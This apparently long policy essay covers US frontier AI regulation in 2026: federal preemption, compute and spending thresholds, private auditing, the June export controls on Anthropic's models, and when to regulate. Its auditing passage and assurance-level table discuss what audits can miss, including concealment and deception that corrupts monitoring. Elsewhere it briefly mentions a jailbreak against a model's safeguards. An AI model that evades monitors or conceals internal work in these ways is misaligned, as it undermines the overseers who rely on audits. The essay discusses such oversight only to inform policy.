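Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. The first is disclosing information about catastrophic risks, including a developer's safety practices and test results. The second is outside auditing and verification, including any requirement to get approval before training or releasing a model. The third is reporting safety incidents to the state. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

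States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. They could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. If Utah had passed HB 286, for example, Section 9(b) would probably have voided the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports but not those for child protection plans.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers appears to fall outside the clause's three areas, so it might survive. So might a state law requiring a shutdown switch, as SB 1047 would have, because a switch is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. Read literally, the clause would then void California's mild disclosure rules but leave room for one of the toughest duties in the bill Newsom vetoed. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and a court might interpret the auditing clause broadly to prevent it.

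Compared with the June draft, Section 9(b) covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban on state rules could remain, leaving developers with neither set of rules to follow. The post says one sentence would fix this. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) also treats the bill as an improvement that is not yet good enough.

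On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline that would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and California gave them three, California could not enforce its deadline under the bill as introduced. Under a floor it could, and a company that sells the same model everywhere would probably meet the three-day deadline for all its incidents. Either version would override a state law that allowed 30 days.

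Many laws are harder to compare than deadlines. If one state required more frequent audits than Congress did but let companies publish less about them, somebody, probably a judge, would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it is unknown how she would settle such cases.

### Why Ball could back disclosure and preemption together

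In autumn 2025 Ball published his own draft federal law, which combined transparency duties for frontier developers with a temporary ban on several kinds of state AI law. The two parts are compatible because preemption limits which government can impose duties on developers, not what those duties can be. People in Ohio can read a safety plan that a company publishes for California, so little is lost by having a single national duty if it is as strong as the state one.

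Preemption also fits his fear of path dependence, since 50 legislatures have more chances than one Congress to lock in a bad rule. Butler argues the opposite, calling the states "laboratories of democracy". A bad federal rule can persist too, and if states aren't allowed to try alternatives, nobody will have a better example to copy.

Libertarians are in an awkward position because they defend trial and error by companies but want to stop it among state legislatures. Their best reply is that one state's experiment affects the others. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for everyone.

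Like Ball's preferred system, the FRONTIER Act requires disclosure, relies on private verifiers under government supervision, and uses development spending to identify the largest companies, though it keeps a compute threshold for coverage. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, Ball was working for OpenAI, which it would regulate.

Safety advocates could support most of the same duties, and some would give up state laws in return for a strong enough federal one. They disagree with Ball about how strong the federal law must be and whether states may go further. Trahan's floor would keep the part of the deal they and Ball agree on, but developers would still face different rules in different states, so Ball would lose much of what he hoped to gain from preemption.

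### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they will decide which bills get hearings and votes, but they will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

The result makes it much less likely that Congress will override state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws will keep setting the standard companies must meet, because Democratic proposals generally set federal minimums that states can exceed. Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, is drafting a testing and disclosure bill that would also set a federal minimum. He would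 reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are harder to judge. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in January, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, she would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

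Those changes would please the advocates who found the original too weak. But the National Law Review article lists the FRONTIER Act among the bills that the filibuster favours, because it has sponsors from both parties. If Trahan loses Obernolte's support, the bill may appeal more to safety advocates but be less likely to become law. Trump has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but a floor would let California impose heavier burdens.

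The veto gives libertarians some reason for optimism. Writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londoño (2026) argues that a Congress eager to regulate and a president who prefers a light touch could settle on modest rules that address the main concerns. This position is softer than opposing all AI-specific law, but Londoño expects the alternative to be heavier regulation.

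Public opinion may push Republicans towards a deal. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two issues, so it may have counted voters who are angry about electricity bills but have no view on audits of frontier models.

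Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that the election leaves the December 2025 order in force and its litigation task force in place. The task force may soon have more laws to challenge, since Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans and won full control of six more state governments.

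## Whether government can write and enforce workable rules

People who say the government cannot regulate AI competently may mean that officials know too little, that their rules would cover the wrong things, or that they would abuse their discretion. An agency can hire people who understand the technology, a legislature can redraft a rule that covers the wrong companies, and courts can restrain an official who favours some companies over others. But a remedy for one problem can make another worse. If Congress lets an agency rewrite its rules every year to keep up with the technology, the agency also gets more chances to punish a company it dislikes.

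Libertarian sceptics worry most that officials will abuse their discretion. Dean Ball shares that worry and is also a leading critic of rules that apply to particular AI models. Safety advocates often concede that officials know too little, but conclude that the government should hire and train people now.

### Why compute thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls close to threefold each year. Suppose that training a model able to break into a hospital's network takes 10^26 operations today. At a threefold fall each year, it will take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations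 would then not cover a model just as dangerous as the ones its drafters had in mind.

At the same time, chips get cheaper and companies spend more, so more developers pass 10^26 operations each year, including some well behind the frontier. No single threshold can cover only the leading companies and also cover every model that can break into a hospital's computers, because legislators would have to keep raising it for the first goal and lowering it for the second.

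Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, before joining the White House. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released the same month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. The computing power used for that thinking doesn't count as training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

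Deciding what to count is also hard. Developers now train models partly on text written by other models, and a law would have to specify whether the compute used to write that text belongs in the total. It would also have to cover training runs that crash and restart, and any future model that keeps learning after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think each of these questions has several plausible answers. Two states could choose different answers and disagree about whether the same model is covered. Companies would prefer whichever method kept them below the threshold, and regulators would have to spend their time checking the companies' calculations.

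A threshold can still work as a rough first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the law uses proxies all the time, and nobody has yet found a better technical one. The obvious alternative is to regulate models that have a dangerous ability, whatever their size. But a developer can't be sure what a model can do until it has been trained, and if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

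### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this spending threshold to need updating less often because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. It would also leave small companies alone and let the government concentrate its few experts on perhaps five to ten firms.

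They compare banks with drug companies. The government approves drugs one at a time, which makes sense because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous if its manufacturer later makes mistakes. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, which is why much financial regulation applies to the bank itself. AI developers are more like banks in this respect. A company could create dangers that aren't properties of any model, for example by letting a foreign spy steal a valuable training method or by abolishing the internal committee that reviews risky decisions.

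A company-wide rule also avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models and combine them with other software, so a duty to report on each "new" one can lead to arguments about which changes count. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using, and report big decisions between those reports.

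One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in such a small industry. Their definition of covered research is more open to dispute, since it depends on whether a project aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition". Disputes would then be about wording rather than spending, though there would be few of them because there are so few companies.

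The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities get cheaper. Suppose the computing for a model that can help design a bioweapon costs $1 billion today. If the amount of computing needed falls by two-thirds each year and its price stays the same, the cost after four years is about $12 million. Many organisations could afford that, and a law aimed at companies that spend $1 billion a year would miss nearly all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on who may possess such models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They would rather invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal is therefore a way to oversee the first companies to reach a dangerous ability, but other measures would have to deal with everyone who reaches it later.

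### Ball's plan

Ball built on this idea in *What Should Be Done* (2026), a list of 35 thoughts from late June. He had announced his move to OpenAI but had not started there, and he stressed that the proposal was his own.

Ball starts with the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish, which describe how each company intends to manage the most serious risks. California, New York and Illinois now require such frameworks by law, and Ball would make the requirement federal. But readers can't tell from a published framework whether the company follows it, and they learn little about what happens when a company devotes much of its computing power to having its own models develop better ones.

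So Ball would have outside experts audit the companies, checking whether each one keeps to its framework and how it governs the use of AI in AI research. He prefers private organisations because they can pay more than the government, buy computing power quickly and experiment with new methods, such as continuous audits in which AI does some of the checking. He also thinks foreign governments would trust a private body more than an American agency whose politics change with each president. That might spare American companies some of the regulation they face in Europe.

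A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would review applications from prospective auditors and approve those it trusted, perhaps one for cyber risks, another for biological risks and a third for automated AI research. The national-security agencies would continue to test models for the threats they understand best, such as foreign hackers.

Finally, companies would need a reason to cooperate. Congress could make certification compulsory for the largest developers, give certified companies some protection from lawsuits, or have federal agencies buy only from them. Ball expects that insurers and big corporate customers would avoid an uncertified company, so losing a certificate would be expensive even if the law did not require one. But protecting companies from lawsuits would make it harder for people to sue if they were hurt by something the auditors missed, which would weaken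 the incentive that libertarians rely on to make companies careful.

### Whether companies would be marking their own homework

Ball himself raises the objection that the auditors would only be checking a company against its own promises, and he calls it a legitimate criticism. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the leading companies are currently best placed to write a good one. He thinks auditors who worked inside those companies would learn quickly, and that in a few years either they or a government agency might write a common standard.

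This is a sensible account of how to begin, but it leaves out how companies would word their promises once a certificate depended on them. Lawyers will recommend promising only to take "appropriate measures", because a company can hardly fail an audit of something so vague. It could more easily fail if it had promised to test every model for help with bioweapons and to withhold any that scored above a stated level. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its requirements when a rival is careless, so OpenAI could drop a safeguard and an auditor might still find that it had followed the framework exactly.

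Someone outside the company therefore has to set a minimum standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would have a similar job. Both approaches give auditors more to decide, so their honesty matters more.

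A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, whose standards would need the government's approval. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Ball's private system would then depend on competent public oversight, although supervising a handful of auditors is easier than inspecting the laboratories directly.

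### What an audit could find

The paper by Brundage and colleagues has an unusual mix of authors, including Ball, Ramakrishnan, Lauren Wagner of the Abundance Institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people to warn of AI catastrophe. They do not all endorse every claim. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Their costs are loose estimates, and their dates are guesses made in January 2026.

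| Level | Time, cost and readiness | What auditors can examine | What they could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000; possible now | Several versions of one system, with the option of switching off safety filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
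| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, with investment | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; safety records; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027, with investment | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; any decision or process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
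| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027, with investment | Tamper-evident records; data centres, at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At either level, an auditor must largely trust the company not to hide anything important. Such an audit could catch a careless company, but Ball also wants to know how companies use their models to build better ones, and below AAL-3 an auditor could not rule out a secret internal project. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 is currently very difficult to achieve and that AAL-4, which might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China, is not yet feasible.

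The shortage of expert auditors and reliable methods is a bigger obstacle to audits than money. A $5 million audit would take 0.5 percent of a company's $1 billion annual research budget.

The paper also strengthens the case for auditing the whole company. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but never see an internal model with broader permissions and fewer safeguards. Or the company might connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit, and the certificate would no longer describe the system in use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

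### Summer 2026

The Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models in June 2026, before Congress had passed any law on it. Trump had planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in late May but cancelled the ceremony after lobbying from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the period for government access to a model from up to 90 days to 30.

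Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials test models' hacking abilities using classified methods, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help choose those partners. Because the benchmark measures what a model can do, it avoids the problems of counting compute. But if the benchmark is secret, a developer can't work out for itself whether a model will qualify.

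Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Another clause narrows the effect of this limit by preserving agencies' existing powers. The order also doesn't specify what would happen to a company that declined to take part, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) noted two days later.

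At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The department had used an existing power to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public that week. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone.

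The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The Cato Institute (2026) traces the finding to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But if it was right, the directive targeted the wrong thing, because it removed two named models and left the same ability on the market.

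Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the government has controlled exports of encryption software for decades. Using that power to take a popular AI model away from Americans as well as foreigners was new.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and did not think this should become the long-term default. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release of GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary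 framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

This was de facto licensing, in which developers need official approval to release a model even though no statute requires it. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. It described the limited release as the best route to a wider release.

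### How the camps read it

Free-market writers had warned about this from the start. Adam Thierer said on the day of the order that it would continue the "fiction of 'voluntarism'" and could lead to official control over what models say. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but feared that the voluntary reviews could turn into a gatekeeping regime. After the export controls, the essay *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argued that the country might be heading for something "far worse" than an FDA for AI, since a drug company at least knows which trials the FDA expects.

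The events of June support the libertarians' distrust of official discretion, but they don't show that Congress should stay out of AI regulation. Blocking every new AI bill would have left the Commerce Department's export powers intact, and only a statute, or a court's reading of one, can limit how officials use those powers. A libertarian whose main fear is arbitrary power therefore has a reason to want some federal AI law.

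When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would create an involuntary licensing system, and in *What Should Be Done* he claimed that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to win approval, including the officials who gave it. But he did not think the administration was wrong to act, because he considered the danger real. He also rejected the idea, popular with industry figures such as Marc Andreessen, that people who warned about AI had brought the crackdown on themselves. He attributed it to the progress of AI, and blamed advisers who had spent the previous year telling officials not to worry.

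Ball thought the uncertainty would be expensive. A developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay matters. And companies are building data centres assuming they can sell to the whole world. He also made a version of the trial-and-error argument. Anthropic could have improved Fable's safeguards by watching how millions of people used it, but not while the model was switched off.

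One of Ball's predictions quickly proved wrong. He wrote that until a safety standard existed, the government would refuse every company's request to release a model of this strength to the public. Within about two weeks it had lifted the controls on Anthropic and approved GPT-5.6, about a month before it reportedly finished the framework. That is better for the companies than Ball feared, but it suggests that approval depended on negotiation, where favouritism is hardest to detect.

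Safety advocates and their allies disagreed about the order, partly because they had hoped for different things. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took it as a sign that the politics had changed, since doing nothing "was not really a viable option anymore". Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues more hopefully that a workable mandatory system would need, among other things, a government benchmark, even though the order disclaims any such system.

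An advocate could also be encouraged that the government took a frontier model offline within hours, though it could not have done the same to an open-weight model. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile policy undercuts safety and governance around the world. Without a public standard, outsiders can't easily judge whether a restriction ended because a model had become safer or because its developer had negotiated well.

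The three camps agree more about procedure than about the danger. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Ball wants rules that companies can read in advance. Thierer would reject the power altogether but could support most of the limits on it.

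### CAISI's staffing

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that tests frontier models, and it should have been the government's main source of expertise in June. But according to Ball, senior officials had fired its new head, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, a few days after hiring him. Ball also mentions reports that the rest of the staff spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies. He says he knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI.

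Ball was arguing for private auditors at the time, and the government's weakness helps his case. Still, the June order fits his description of a sidelined office. It gives the NSA the decision about covered models and does not mention CAISI, whose parent agency has only a consulting role.

None of this shows that governments can't acquire the knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has several times CAISI's budget, helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. The American shortage looks more like a result of choices about money and personnel than an unavoidable feature of bureaucracy. A sceptic who objects only that officials know too little should therefore change their mind if CAISI were well staffed. Thierer probably would not, because knowledgeable officials can also abuse power, perhaps more effectively.

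### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The export controls came four months into a fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and the administration tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

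The evidence is mixed on whether the export controls were part of the same fight. A legal order cut Anthropic's models off from their whole market, whereas OpenAI received a request and could still serve selected partners. But a simple vendetta would not explain why the administration restricted OpenAI too, and Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

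A secret standard would make the question hard to settle even if every official had acted honestly. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or that holds back one company's model while approving the model of a rival in which the president's family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened, only that nobody outside the government would know under the unpublished framework.

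Ball's plan has this problem too. If a council of political appointees licenses the auditors, a president could appoint people who will revoke the licence of an auditor that gives good marks to a company the president dislikes. Published criteria, fixed terms for council members and a right of appeal would make that harder, but they would also make the system slower and more like the agencies Ball wants to avoid.

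### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Like Ball's plan, the accord uses outside auditors, and it had an advantage over any bill in Congress because it could start at once. But Ball's plan also depends on a government licence for the auditors and on a penalty for companies that lose their certificates. Without these, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can look for another auditor. General law offers some protection, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that lies to consumers about having passed an audit, but a company that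 openly withdrew from the accord would break no law.

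## When to write rules and whether to slow development

When to regulate AI and how fast to develop it are separate questions, although people often argue about both at once. California's SB 53 is an early rule that barely slows developers down, because it mostly requires them to write and publish documents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused a large training run, although no law required it to. So someone can want both early rules and fast progress, or want companies to slow down but think it is too soon to legislate.

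The answers to these two questions still affect each other. Anyone who wants to wait for more information before writing rules is counting on having time to use it, and fast development leaves less time.

### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball made his fullest case for waiting in his interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. The interview came out in December 2025, but they recorded it on 24 September, five days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

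Ball thinks a democratic government is supposed to be reactive, responding to what the people want. He told 80,000 Hours that his months in the White House also taught him how hard it is for the American government to act in advance.

Ball makes an exception for problems whose form is already clear. Researchers know that a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so governments can set standards for stronger encryption before anyone builds one. Apple's iMessage already uses encryption designed to resist such a machine. He puts parts of biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same group. According to Wiblin's summary, transparency rules and whistleblower protections also qualify because they would help in almost any future.

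Ball thinks the governance of AI systems as a whole does not qualify, because nobody knows what the systems will be like. His example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. An AI system might work out how to drive an unfamiliar construction machine by trial and error. Developers might achieve this by letting a model take in an enormous amount of text at once, perhaps 50 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model would not change, so a safety test done before its release would still be informative. But developers might instead find a way for the model to rewrite its own parameters as it works. Each copy could then drift away from the version that the developer tested, and a law built around tests before release would miss those changes.

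Ball also wants more confidence before he recommends a policy than before he invests money based on his forecasts. He does not think being 60 or 70 percent confident in a picture of the future is enough to justify rules for everyone else. He said that even as emperor of the world he would hold back from some things he thinks might be necessary, because he distrusts his own intuitions.

Rob Wiblin compared this to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself. Patients want the doctor's best judgement, including the parts he could not defend to a committee. Ball replied that acting on a guess could do more harm than good on average, and that he was reluctant to force his views on people.

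His higher bar makes most sense for rules that are hard to undo. If a law expires after two years, a mistake does less harm and 60 percent confidence might be enough. A decision to wait also affects everyone. An engineer who is 60 percent sure that a dam will fail leaves the people downstream at risk by keeping quiet.

Ball's last reason is that AGI will change government. He sees little point in extending ageing institutions to cover a technology that may soon make better ones possible. One reply is that these institutions may be the only ones available when AGI arrives.

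### Wiblin's case for starting early

Wiblin would rather have rules in place a couple of years before anyone needs them. A government that waits until the danger is obvious may run out of time to hire people and set up the system. Starting early also lets officials see what goes wrong and revise the rules each year. He doubts that waiting will bring clarity, since AI keeps changing and shows no sign of slowing down.

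He admitted that the weak point in this is that legislators tend to pass a rule and then turn to something else. If they never revise the rule, writing it early only means writing it with less information.

The short record of AI law gives only limited support for path dependence. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law, and President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting requirement for large models about 15 months after it began. But Colorado's original act never took full effect, and the federal requirement had little time to produce the staff, compliance industry and profiting companies that usually keep an old rule in place.

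SB 53 shows why revision is difficult even when everyone can see the need for it. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust part of the law by regulation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that power, along with mandatory audits that would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. Companies no longer have to worry that the attorney general will expand the law, but the legislature now has to make any updates itself. People who fear path dependence often also distrust official discretion, and in this case limiting discretion made the law harder to change.

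A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, avoids some of this conflict. It works less well when renewal becomes a habit. Congress has repeatedly extended Section 702, the surveillance power it created in 2008, despite fierce arguments each time.

### How o1 changed Ball's mind

Ball began writing about SB 1047 in February 2024, the day after its text appeared, and opposed it strongly. He liked the late amendments, and by then he thought supporters had a plausible case. He still found the liability provisions premature, disliked the compute threshold and was less confident than the bill's supporters about what the catastrophic risks were. He told 80,000 Hours that he ended up moderately opposed.

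About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. Ball used it a little and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was not far off. That made serious risks seem closer and easier to picture. A year later he supported SB 53.

New evidence may not be the only reason Ball changed his mind. SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 had, and Ball said that he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better. He had also never objected to every part of SB 1047. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, he called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry".

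Still, o1's jump in capability was enough to make him support a modest law, even without an accident. Another jump like it might change his view again.

In February 2026, Ball still opposed stronger rules. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay on his Substack, Hyperdimensional, lists safety standards, cybersecurity rules and testing requirements that did not exist for frontier AI. He did not want the government to impose them yet, because he thought officials would probably design them badly and make safety worse. He concluded that trusting the companies was the best available option, but he also thought outside experts should start checking the companies' claims within a year or two. By June he had published a plan for those checks.

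### When an early rule is worth the risk

A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the chance that waiting allows a catastrophe that an early rule would have prevented, and let H be the cost of that catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the early rule turns out to be bad and persists, and let L be the cost if it does. Acting early is worthwhile if

pH > qL.

Suppose H is 100, in any unit, and q is 0.5, so that an early rule has an even chance of being a lasting mistake. The smallest p that justifies the rule then depends on how much damage a bad rule would do. The kinds of rule in the table are examples, and the numbers are invented.

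| Example | L | qL | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light disclosure duty | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 percent |
| Yearly audits | 10 | 5 | 5 percent |
| Licence for each model | 40 | 20 | 20 percent |

People can misjudge p by forgetting that a catastrophe has to happen during the wait and that the early rule would have to prevent it. If the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is 10 percent and the rule would stop one in five, p is only 2 percent. That is high enough to justify the disclosure duty but not the audits.

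Safety advocates mostly dispute the values of p and H. They think the danger may arrive soon, and many of them would put the harm of extinction far above 100. If H is 10,000, the break-even for licensing falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to policy based on guesses about extinction because, when H is that large, a tiny shift in a made-up probability can change the answer.

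Adam Thierer thinks p is small because the harms are not yet tangible, and he cites nuclear power as evidence that L is large. Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that H could be enormous, but he also thinks p is small because he doubts that a government rule would prevent the catastrophe.

Ball mainly disputes q and L. He thinks early rules are likely to be wrong and hard to remove, and fears they could help cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. For example, a safety law that eliminated open models might leave a few companies with overwhelming power. If the worst result of a bad rule is as bad as the catastrophe, L is also 100 and the break-even p is 50 percent.

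Ball also has a reason to think that p is low. In *2023* (published in 2026), he rejects the idea that an AI system could transform the world merely by existing, too quickly for people to influence what happens. If he is right, a government that waits will usually get another chance to act.

The formula slightly understates the case for early rules because it assumes that no bad rule could come later. Suppose a year's experience would reduce q from 0.5 to 0.2, with L at 40. Waiting then saves 0.3 × 40, or 12, rather than 20, and the break-even p for acting now falls from 20 percent to 12 percent. Waiting is worth more the faster people learn, so anyone who favours waiting should also favour measures that produce information in the meantime.

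Disclosure rules win wide support because they do little damage if they are wrong and help people estimate the other numbers. They also appeal to people who disagree about p, because a libertarian's estimate of 1 percent and an advocate's estimate of 20 percent are both above the break-even of 0.5 percent.

But a rule that imposes little burden may not prevent much. Zvi Mowshowitz complains, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He expects a company could satisfy a reporting law on paper if it wanted to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI safety organisation, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within a day of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Ball took no position on the accusation, but he thought the dispute showed a lack of auditing. He compared the situation to a law requiring Walmart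 to publish its accounts in a world without auditors.

### The appeals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the letter as a request for help building the means to slow down in case that ever becomes necessary.

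The letter's request was modest, which probably helped it attract support. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The request resembles Fist and Khan's case for preparing early.

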